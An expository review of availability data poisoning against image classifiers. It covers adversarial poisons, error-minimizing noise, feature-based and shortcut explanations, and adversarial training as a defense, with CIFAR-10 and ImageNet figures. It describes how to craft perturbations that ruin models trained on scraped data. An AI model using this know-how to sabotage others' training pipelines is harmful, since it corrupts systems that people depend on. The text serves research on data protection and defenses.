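# Adversarially robust surrogates and victims in data poisoning transfer

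## Surrogates, victims and the two kinds of features

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to damage or steer a machine-learning model later trained on it. In availability poisoning, the bluntest form, the poisoner perturbs the data so that the model does badly on ordinary test data. With images, the perturbations are usually too faint for a person to notice, and the labels are unchanged. The motive need not be hostile. A social media company may perturb its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who scrapes them and trains a classifier on them gets a useless one. Training images perturbed by their owner for this purpose are called unlearnable examples. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat availability poisoning and the making of unlearnable examples as closely related and distinguish them mainly by intent.

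A poisoner rarely has access to the victim, the model that someone else trains on the poisoned data. Instead, the poisoner computes perturbations on their own model, the surrogate, and relies on the damage carrying over to the victim. It often does when both networks are trained ordinarily. The outcome is harder to predict when the surrogate, the victim or both are adversarially trained, which makes a network resistant to small changes in its input. Adversarially trained networks rely on different properties of an image than ordinarily trained ones, so a perturbation aimed at the properties one network uses may not affect those used by another. Most experiments on this question concern image classification and date from 2021 to 2024.

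### The poisoner's problem

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) assume that the poisoner can perturb the training data but does not know the victim's architecture, initialization or training routine. The victim then trains from scratch on the perturbed data, and its accuracy on clean data measures how well the attack worked. The poison budget, ε, caps the change to any pixel value, usually at 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

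In most experiments the poisoner perturbs every training image. This is realistic for a company releasing its whole archive, but it overstates how well the method works for one person whose photographs will end up among millions of others.

The poisoner's aim takes the form of an optimization problem on two levels:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

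Here $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to it, $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from the label. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The right-hand side describes the victim's training on the perturbed images. On the left-hand side, the poisoner chooses the perturbations within the budget that give the trained network the highest loss on new, clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

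Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. Fowl and colleagues note that a single gradient step on the perturbations would require unrolling the victim's entire training run and differentiating back through it. The poisoner also does not know the details of that run. It therefore substitutes a surrogate for the victim and solves an easier problem. One option is to train the surrogate on clean data, freeze it, and perturb each image against the frozen network. Perturbed images that raise the surrogate's loss and keep their original labels are called adversarial poisons. Another option is to train the surrogate and the perturbations together, which is how error-minimizing noise is made.

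Of the 38 protective methods that Li and colleagues tabulate, 34 need a surrogate. They warn that these methods may become less effective as the surrogate differs more from the real target. The most obvious difference is in architecture, but the two can also differ in what their training minimizes. The right-hand side of the formula describes a victim that minimizes the loss on the data as given. If the victim's training minimizes something else, the poisoner has solved the wrong problem, however closely the two architectures match.

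### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i).$$

A network trained in this way can be highly accurate and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation chosen to make the network err. Adversarial training builds the perturbation into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly kept:

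$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r} L(f_\theta(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i).$$

For each image, the inner maximization searches within a training radius $r$ for the perturbation $\eta_i$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. A robust victim trains on images that the poisoner has already altered, so its loss is computed at $x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i$. The poisoner fixes $\delta_i$ once, before the victim is trained, whereas adversarial training keeps recomputing $\eta_i$ against the current network.

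The usual tool for the inner maximization is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel would raise the loss. It keeps only the signs of these gradients and moves every pixel by the same fixed step, up or down accordingly. If a pixel has now strayed further than $r$ from its original value, PGD clips it back to the limit (the "projection"). It then repeats the cycle from the new image. In symbols, with step size α and clipping Π,

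$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Poisoners use the same procedure on their surrogates, changing the plus sign to a minus when they want to lower the loss instead of raising it.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that it reached peaks of very similar height. They took this as good evidence that PGD comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can achieve, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

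Natural accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test data, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test data that an attacker has perturbed within a stated radius. A measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because the attacker may have missed perturbations that would cause more errors. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had an accuracy at radius 8/255 of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Its natural accuracy was 87.3%, while the same architecture reached 95.2% under standard training. Training methods have since improved, and these figures are only of historical interest, but the loss of natural accuracy matters for poisoning. A robust victim can be several points less accurate than a standard one even without poison in the data, so an experimenter has to subtract that loss before attributing any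 of the difference to the poison.

### Error-minimizing noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, approached the poisoner's problem from an unexpected side. An adversarial example raises the loss. They looked for noise that lowers it, on the reasoning that an example with almost no loss gives the network almost no reason to change, and so teaches it little. Their objective is a minimum inside a minimum:

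$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds, for each image, the perturbation within budget that makes the surrogate most confident of the correct label. The outer part trains the surrogate on the perturbed images. In practice the two alternate. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate trains for ten steps, then PGD with the reversed sign runs for twenty steps on every image, and the cycle repeats until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed training images. Huang and colleagues stress that the surrogate should train only a little between rounds. Presumably, if the network had already fitted the images, there would be no loss left for the noise to reduce.

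This objective does not include test accuracy. The method is based on a guess about what will make training fail, and the evidence for it is experimental. With noise made on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, a new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images scored 19.93% on clean test images, compared with 94.77% after training on clean ones. Random guessing would score 10%. The same noise also reduced accuracy on other architectures, to 18.89% for a ResNet-50, 20.25% for a DenseNet-121 and 29.00% for the older VGG-11. All of these victims used standard training.

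Those figures are for noise computed separately for each image. Huang and colleagues also made a class-wise version, in which all images of a class share one noise pattern, and it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%. They think the two versions work differently. A shared pattern predicts the label perfectly, so the network learns the pattern and ignores the rest of the image. They see no such explicit link when each image has its own pattern, and explain that version by the idea that examples with little loss contribute little to training.

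The protection covers only the perturbed images. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of the training set image by image, the victim reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed images therefore added little, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. That may be enough for someone who only wants their own pictures to be useless for training, but a poisoner who wants the victim to fail outright needs control of nearly all the data.

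### Robust and non-robust features

What a surrogate and a victim have in common, when damage passes from one to the other, is easiest to describe in terms of features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the vocabulary. For a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

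$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r} y\,f(x+\eta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps predict the label on ordinary data, but an adversary can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label using a small perturbation. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the perturbation radius $r$. Standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds of features, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on features that the inner maximization can make misleading.

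The definitions matter only if images contain useful non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues designed a test for them. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, such as cat. They then labeled the image "cat", so to a person it looks like a mislabeled photograph of a dog. They built an entire training set this way, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on ordinary images with ordinary labels. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

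When they chose the target classes at random, the classifier scored 63.3% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the scores were 87.9% and 96.6%. In another version, they used a consistent target mapping, which pushes every image of one class towards the same wrong class and uses a different wrong class for each original class. The CIFAR-10 score was then 43.7%.

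The lower number is arguably the better evidence. With random targets, a perturbation might add a trace of some robust cat feature, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could produce a small amount of accuracy. Under the consistent mapping, relying on robust features lowers the classifier's accuracy. Every "cat" in the training set visibly resembles a dog, so a network that learned from what is visible would call real dogs cats. The classifier still scored 43.7%, which means that the faint perturbations carried a good deal of genuine information about the classes.

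This finding matters for poisoning because it means a surrogate can plant features in an image that another network will learn from. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. They found that the better an architecture learned from these images, the more easily adversarial examples from the original network fooled standard classifiers of that architecture. On this account, transfer depends on how many brittle features two networks share.

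The way the data-generating model was trained also matters. A companion experiment started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in nearly the same way as a chosen training image. The adjusted image was then given the training image's label. Standard training on a set of these images produced a classifier with fair natural accuracy and substantial robustness. When a standard network replaced the robust one in generating the images, the resulting classifier had good natural accuracy but almost no robustness. Neither new classifier was adversarially trained, so the difference between them came from the data.

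The account has gaps, some of which Ilyas and colleagues mention themselves. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything that generalizes, so useful non-robust features may not be the only source of adversarial vulnerability. The formal definitions are also looser than the intuition behind them, since a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one can satisfy them. Finally, nobody can list a deep network's features and sort them into robust and non-robust, so claims that a particular poison acts on robust features are usually inferred from which networks it damages.

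### A toy model

The difference between the two kinds of learner can be calculated in a small artificial example, with numbers chosen for convenience. The example simplifies a model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each input consists of 101 independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. The first is the robust feature, with mean $y$. The other hundred are weak features, each with mean $0.1\cdot y$. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 54% of the time. All hundred together do so 84% of the time, exactly as often as the robust feature alone.

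A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. Its natural accuracy is $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\|w\|_2)$, where $w$ is the list of weights, μ is the list of means for $y=+1$ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard learner maximizes this accuracy by weighting each feature by its mean, so it uses the hundred weak features as well as the stronger one. The total then has mean $1+100\times0.01=2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(1.41)$, or about 92%.

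An adversary who can shift every number by up to 0.2 can turn a weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, but can only lower the robust feature's mean from 1 to 0.8. In the worst case, a feature with positive weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i(\mu_i-0.2)$, so a learner trained to withstand this shift should subtract 0.2 from every mean and ignore any feature whose result is below zero. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived this rule as the optimal linear solution for two Gaussian classes when the adversary may shift each coordinate by a fixed amount. In the toy model, the rule removes all hundred weak features. The robust learner uses only the robust feature and has a natural accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, about 84%.

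| Learner | Weight on the robust feature | Weight on each weak feature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained at radius 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 84% | 79% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off of this kind can be unavoidable. In their version, the robust feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the adversary can shift each weak feature by at least twice its mean. Any classifier with a natural accuracy of at least 99% then has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, regardless of the amount of training data. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain cut-off.

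Unlike in the toy model, the features of a deep network are not separate coordinates that an adversary can shift one at a time, and adversarial training at 8/255 surely does not remove every non-robust feature and keep every robust one. The toy model is useful for working out the direction of an effect, but it cannot predict the size of that effect on CIFAR-10.

### Four pairings

Test-time attacks give some reason to think that surrogate and target need the same kind of training for an attack to transfer. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD computed on different source networks. Perturbations computed on the network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Those from a separately trained robust copy cut it to 64.2%, and those from a copy with standard training only to 86.0%.

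These numbers may not hold for poisoning. A test-time attack targets a network that is already trained, whereas a poison influences the training, and a victim may learn from planted features that would never have fooled it after training. The pairings of surrogate and victim need to be tested in poisoning experiments.

When the surrogate and victim are both standard, both use the weak features, and the open question is how much damage a perturbation does through them. If only the victim is robust, it should ignore most of what a standard surrogate can plant, so adversarial training would defend against poisoning. The outcome is less clear when only the surrogate is robust. The surrogate ignores many of the features that the victim uses, but the victim also uses robust features, and perturbing those might still mislead it.

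The remaining case is a robust surrogate with a robust victim. Huang and colleagues suggested a step toward it, proposing to craft their noise on robust features taken from an adversarially trained network. Robust error-minimizing noise, which keeps the loss small even after an adversary perturbs the example again, is designed for a similar purpose. In this case the two networks rely on the same kind of features, but by definition small perturbations cannot reverse those features, and the poisoner's budget allows only small perturbations.

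## Adversarial examples from a standard surrogate, kept under their original labels

People usually make adversarial examples to fool a trained network. Fowl and colleagues instead put them into the training set under their original labels. The surrogate and victim both used standard training, so these experiments are the baseline for judging how making either network robust changes the results.

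### Two objectives and a recipe

The method swaps the poisoner's two-level problem for an ordinary attack on a frozen surrogate, whose parameters $\theta^*$ come from training on clean data. In the untargeted version, the poisoner pushes each image away from its own label as far as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

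In the class-targeted version, the poisoner pulls each image towards a chosen wrong class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

Here $g$ permutes the labels, leaving none in place, so every image in a class has the same wrong target label. For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues moved every label three places along the list of classes, so they perturbed cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". The poisoner uses the wrong label $g(y_i)$ only to compute the perturbation. In both versions, the poisoned image enters the training set under its original label $y_i$, so a poisoned cat is still labeled "cat".

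The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs, and the attack ran 250 steps of PGD within a budget of 8/255. It also used differentiable data augmentation, where each step passes the image through a random transformation, such as a crop, and carries the gradient back through it to the pixels. The noise should then remain effective under similar transformations in the victim's training. The augmentation matters little. In a test with a different optimizer, leaving it out raised a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy from 6.17% to 6.96%.

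The attack is much more effective with more steps. A ResNet-18 victim had 76.35% accuracy after a one-step attack, 16.53% after 50 steps of PGD, 9.87% after 100 steps and 6.25% after 250 steps. Using too few steps may have made the idea look unpromising at first. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that Huang and colleagues had tried adversarial examples made with 20 steps and found that they did not work as training noise.

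Each perturbation depends only on the surrogate and the image, so a company can poison photographs as users upload them. Making error-minimizing noise, by contrast, requires developing the noise and the surrogate together on the whole collection.

### Damage across architectures and datasets

Fowl and colleagues trained five kinds of victim from scratch on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The table gives each victim's accuracy on clean test images, in percent.

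| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

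At the larger budget, nearly every victim scored below 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Random noise within the same budget left a ResNet-18 at 90.52% accuracy, so the damage comes from the perturbation's direction, not its size. Error-minimizing noise, by comparison, leaves a ResNet-18 at about 20%.

The next table compares surrogates, with the untargeted attack kept at 8/255. "ConvNet" is Fowl and colleagues' name for a generic convolutional network.

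| Surrogate | VGG19 victim | ResNet-18 victim | GoogLeNet victim | DenseNet-121 victim | MobileNetV2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |

Matching the victim's architecture gave the poisoner no advantage here. Poisons made on the ResNet-18 surrogate did the most damage to every victim, including VGG19 and MobileNetV2, which were damaged less by poisons made on their own architectures. A poorly chosen surrogate weakens the attack by some ten or fifteen points but still leaves the victim useless.

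Other groups have reproduced the effect on a ResNet-18, with somewhat different numbers. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.96% after training on the class-targeted poisons, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.21%. In the 2023 paper, the attack was weaker against a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer reached 31.33% on the poisoned data, compared with 84.99% on clean data.

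On ImageNet, class-targeted poisons reduced accuracy far more than untargeted ones. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted poisons at 8/255 reduced this to 36.63%, and class-targeted poisons at the same size reduced it to 1.45%. Class-targeted poisons at 4/255 still reduced it to 3.57%.

Fowl and colleagues hypothesize that untargeted attacks on ImageNet push images into a relatively small number of classes. If images from hundreds of classes all acquire the same few sets of features, those features would not help the victim predict the label, and it would learn to ignore them. A permutation would avoid this, because each set of planted features goes with exactly one label. The strength of untargeted poisons also varied with the starting point of the attack, and they suspect this is because the starting point has a large effect on which classes images end up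 in. The untargeted figures they report come from one of their better poisoned datasets, so a poisoner who runs the attack only once may do worse.

### Real features under the wrong label

The ResNet-18 victim fit its poisoned training images, classifying 99.99% of them correctly, but it classified only 6.16% of their clean originals correctly. Most of the original photographs are therefore adversarial examples for this victim, since they lie within 8/255 of images that it classifies correctly.

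Fowl and colleagues explain this using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. To make the surrogate classify a dog as a cat, the perturbation has to add features that the surrogate associates with cats. The image is still labeled "dog", so the victim learns to associate these features with dogs. It then classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, because the photograph naturally has the same features.

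The toy model from the previous section shows how such a victim can do worse than chance. It had one robust feature with mean $y$ and a hundred weak features with mean $0.1\cdot y$. All the standard surrogate's weights are positive, so a poisoner with a budget of 0.2 raises the surrogate's loss most by shifting every feature by $-0.2\cdot y$. The robust feature's mean becomes $0.8\cdot y$, and the weak features' means flip to $-0.1\cdot y$. A standard victim trained on this data gives the robust feature a weight of 0.8 and each weak feature a weight of −0.1. Its accuracy on poisoned inputs is $\Phi(1.28)$, or 90%. On clean inputs its weighted total has mean $0.8-100\times0.01=-0.2$ and standard deviation 1.28, so its accuracy is $\Phi(-0.16)$, or 44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

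The real victims' mistakes follow the same pattern. When Fowl and colleagues trained a victim on class-targeted poisons, it confused the same pairs of classes on clean test images as the surrogate had under attack, but in the opposite direction. If the poisoner perturbed dogs so that the surrogate classified them as cats, the victim mistakes clean cats for dogs. We would not expect these particular errors from a victim that had merely failed to learn.

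Relabeling provides a more direct test. Fowl and colleagues left the untargeted poison images unchanged but replaced each original label with the surrogate's prediction for the perturbed image, so a dog that the surrogate classified as a cat was labeled "cat". A new ResNet-18 scored 78.98% on clean test images when trained with hard labels, which name a single class, and 75.69% when trained with soft labels, which give the surrogate's probability for every class. Training on the same images with their original labels had produced 6.25%. A victim cannot use relabeling as a defense because it requires the poisoner's surrogate, and the victim lacks the clean data needed to train it.

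One weakness of the test is that labels computed by a trained network contain information about that network, whatever the images are. A linear learner would recover another linear classifier's weights from enough varied inputs labeled with that classifier's outputs, even if the inputs were random. To measure this effect, Fowl and colleagues ran the surrogate on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained new networks on those pictures with the surrogate's CIFAR-10 labels. The ResNet-18 scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10, and the best of the five architectures scored 40.71%. The labels alone therefore contain some useful information, but both scores are well below 78.98%. However, house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs. Natural images of animals and vehicles outside the ten classes would have been a stricter control and might have produced higher scores.

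In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabeled the class-targeted poisons with their target classes and then deleted every image that had originally shown a cat. Under the three-place shift, the remaining images labeled "cat" showed airplanes with faint cat features added. A network trained on this set could still recognize clean photographs of cats.

The network trained without the cat images could no longer recognize frogs, because those images had been perturbed towards "frog" and were the only ones with that label. The frog images were still in the training set, labeled "truck" to match their perturbations, and the network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks. It had evidently learned from the visible content of the images as well as from the perturbations.

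### What the poisoner needs

The poisoner has to train the surrogate on clean data before making any poison. A social media company has plenty of such data, but a private person protecting a few photographs would have to find a suitable pretrained network. Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial examples often transfer between networks and even between datasets, so the requirement might be less strict than it seems.

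A more serious limit is that the attacker must control almost all of the training data. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set was clean and 90% poisoned, the victim's accuracy recovered to 85.34%, slightly above the 82.30% from training on the clean 10% alone. With half the data clean, the victim scored 92.20% with the poisons and 92.48% without them. On ImageNet, with 10% of the data clean, it scored 47.81% with the poisons and 45.18% without. As with error-minimizing noise, the poisoned images are of little use to whoever scrapes them, but they do not stop the victim from learning from clean ones.

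A poisoner who controls all of the victim's training data for a particular class doesn't need to control the rest of the dataset. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues poisoned the training photographs of 50 people and left those of more than 10,000 others clean. Average accuracy on the 50 people fell from 86% to 8%, compared with 16% under error-minimizing noise. The clean photographs of other people evidently did little to correct what the network had learned about these 50.

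Fowl and colleagues also list adversarial training by the victim as a limitation, since it prevents most of the damage, though it requires more computation and lowers natural accuracy.

### Features or shortcuts

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler explanation, that the noise acts as a shortcut and need not resemble anything in a real image. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. Huang and colleagues had already explained their class-wise noise this way. Yu and colleagues extend the explanation to noise computed separately for each image, including adversarial poisons.

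Their first evidence came from training a linear classifier to predict each image's label from the noise alone, which they obtained by subtracting the clean image from the poisoned one. The classifier fitted 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial noise and 100% of the class-targeted noise, compared with 49.9% of the clean images. It also fitted 100% of error-minimizing noise and of two other kinds. Noise that a linear classifier can sort by label is called linearly separable.

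They then made separable noise without any surrogate. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a hypercube, enlarged each coordinate into an 8×8-pixel patch, and scaled the result down until it was barely visible. The noise took less than three seconds to generate and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54%. Separability alone was not enough. Noise without the patches was just as separable, but a victim that used ordinary random crops and flips kept a high accuracy.

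This experiment shows that a shortcut can ruin a network, but not that adversarial poisons work the same way, because noise made of real but mislabeled features may also be linearly separable. The noise in the toy model is perfectly separable, since the perturbation is $-0.2$ on every number for one class and $+0.2$ for the other, yet the damage comes from reversing features that clean inputs also have.

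Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, explain why the same thing happens in real networks. They consider a two-layer network with random weights $W$ and $a$, two classes, and noise made in a single gradient step. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the noise is a positive multiple of

$$-y\,W^\top D_x a,$$

where the matrix $D_x$ keeps only the hidden units that are active at $x$. About half the units are active for any input. The vector $W^\top D_x a$ therefore points in roughly the same direction as $W^\top a$, with an inner product of about ½. Since $W^\top a$ does not depend on the input, the noise for one class lies on one side of a fixed plane and the noise for the other class on the opposite side. The argument does not involve the content of the images at all. In a ResNet-18 trained at a normal learning rate,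 the noise was no longer perfectly separable, but a linear classifier still fitted it better than it fitted the images. Separable noise is thus what one should expect from a gradient attack, whether or not the victim uses it as a shortcut.

The two explanations predict different mistakes by the victim. Suppose the toy model has another hundred numbers that are pure noise in clean data, and the poisoner adds $0.2\cdot y$ to each. A standard victim gives them a combined weight that is useless at test time, and its clean accuracy falls from 92% to $\Phi(2/\sqrt6)$, or 79%. More such numbers would bring its accuracy closer to 50%, the level of guessing, but never below. Mislabeled features can push accuracy below chance because they can make a network systematically wrong. On CIFAR-10, the four architectures that Yu and colleagues trained on synthetic noise scored between 10.6% and 28.3%, all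 above the 10% expected from guessing, while adversarial poisons at 8/255 mostly left their victims at 6% or 7%. The relabeling result also favors the mislabeled-features explanation, since a network that had learned only to match meaningless patterns with new labels would still be guessing on clean images.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took a victim ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the network had learned useful features and merely connected them to the wrong labels, this retraining should restore its accuracy.

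| Data on which the network trained first | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisons | 69.99% |
| Error-minimizing noise, separate for each image | 39.56% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 43.31% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 66.79% |

The adversarial poisons left by far the most useful features of the three published methods. The last row complicates the comparison, because random patterns carry no class features but still allowed 66.79% accuracy. That figure comes from early in training, before the network depended on the patterns, and its features got worse afterwards. With adversarial poisons, the features improved throughout training, even though test accuracy stayed below chance. This doesn't give the victim a practical remedy, because in Fowl and colleagues' experiments a network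 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82.30%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned images, subtracted each image's component along the classifier's weights, and trained a new network on the result. This raised accuracy from 25.75% to 87.99% on Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, but only from 7.96% to 14.74% on adversarial poisons. One reason is that adversarial noise is linearly separable only in isolation. When it is added to photographs, a linear classifier fits 62.40% of them, compared with 53.94% of clean ones, and cannot pick out the noise. The failure is weak evidence for the feature account, because the procedure also failed on autoregressive noise, a synthetic kind that contains no class features. This noise is less linearly separable than clean images and still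 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%, so a poison can work without being linearly separable.

The dispute has continued into 2026. Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier as the surrogate and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77% with noise that took under a minute to compute. They argue that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. But their noise also contains class content, because they train the linear classifier on clean images and then subtract from each image a pattern that the classifier associates with the correct label. The result is close to an untargeted adversarial example for a linear surrogate, so either the class content or the more linear behavior could explain why the noise works.

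Zhu and colleagues object to the shortcut account because linear classifiers trained on unlearnable data still score over 30% on CIFAR-10, while deep networks fall to about 10%. A linear shortcut should mislead a linear classifier most of all. The objection has some force, although a linear classifier has less accuracy to lose, since it fits only about half of the clean training images. Zhu and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between the features a network computes from clean images and those it computes from poisoned ones, which is how much one set of features reveals about the other. Effective poisons reduce this mutual information, and across the methods they tested, the reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. But planting mislabeled features and planting a shortcut would both reduce it, so a reduction doesn't show which of the two occurred.

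A robust surrogate offers a better test, because it can produce separable noise while relying on different features. Zhang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, noise from an adversarially trained network was substantially more separable than noise from a standard one. If separability made poisons effective, poisons from robust surrogates should work very well against standard victims, but when Fowl and colleagues tried a robust surrogate, its poisons were ineffective.

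## Adversarial training by the victim

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect networks from attacks at test time, but it can also help against images altered before training. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that it limits the damage if the training radius is at least as large as the poison budget, and tests it on six poisons. In practice, a much smaller radius is often enough.

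### An upper bound on the clean loss

Suppose the poisoner turns a clean image $x$ into $x+\delta$ and changes no pixel by more than ε. Distance is symmetric, so the clean image also lies within ε of the poisoned one. An adversarially trained victim looks for the highest loss among all the points within $r$ of the poisoned image. If $r\ge\varepsilon$, the clean image is one of these points, since the perturbation $\eta=-\delta$ leads straight back to it. The highest loss in a region is at least the loss at any single point in it, so the loss that the victim minimizes is never smaller than the loss on the clean image. Averaging over the training set gives

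$$\frac1n\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r}L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i)\qquad\text{if } r\ge\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the ordinary loss on clean images that the victim has never seen. The right-hand side is the adversarial loss on the poisoned images, which the victim can compute and reduce. Tao and colleagues state the result for distributions rather than finite training sets, and it holds for any classifier and any measure of distance between inputs. The proof does not depend on how the poisoner found δ, so the result covers every surrogate, standard or robust.

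The bound helps only if the victim can make the right-hand side small. Every point within $r$ of the poisoned image lies within $r+\varepsilon$ of the clean one, so a network with low loss throughout that larger radius around the clean images would also have low adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. But if the training radius and the poison budget are both 8/255, this requires robustness at 16/255, and Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training at 16/255 still had trouble converging on CIFAR-10. A poisoner may therefore be able to keep the victim's adversarial loss high with perturbations no larger than the victim's training radius, and some later attacks do succeed when the poison budget equals that radius.

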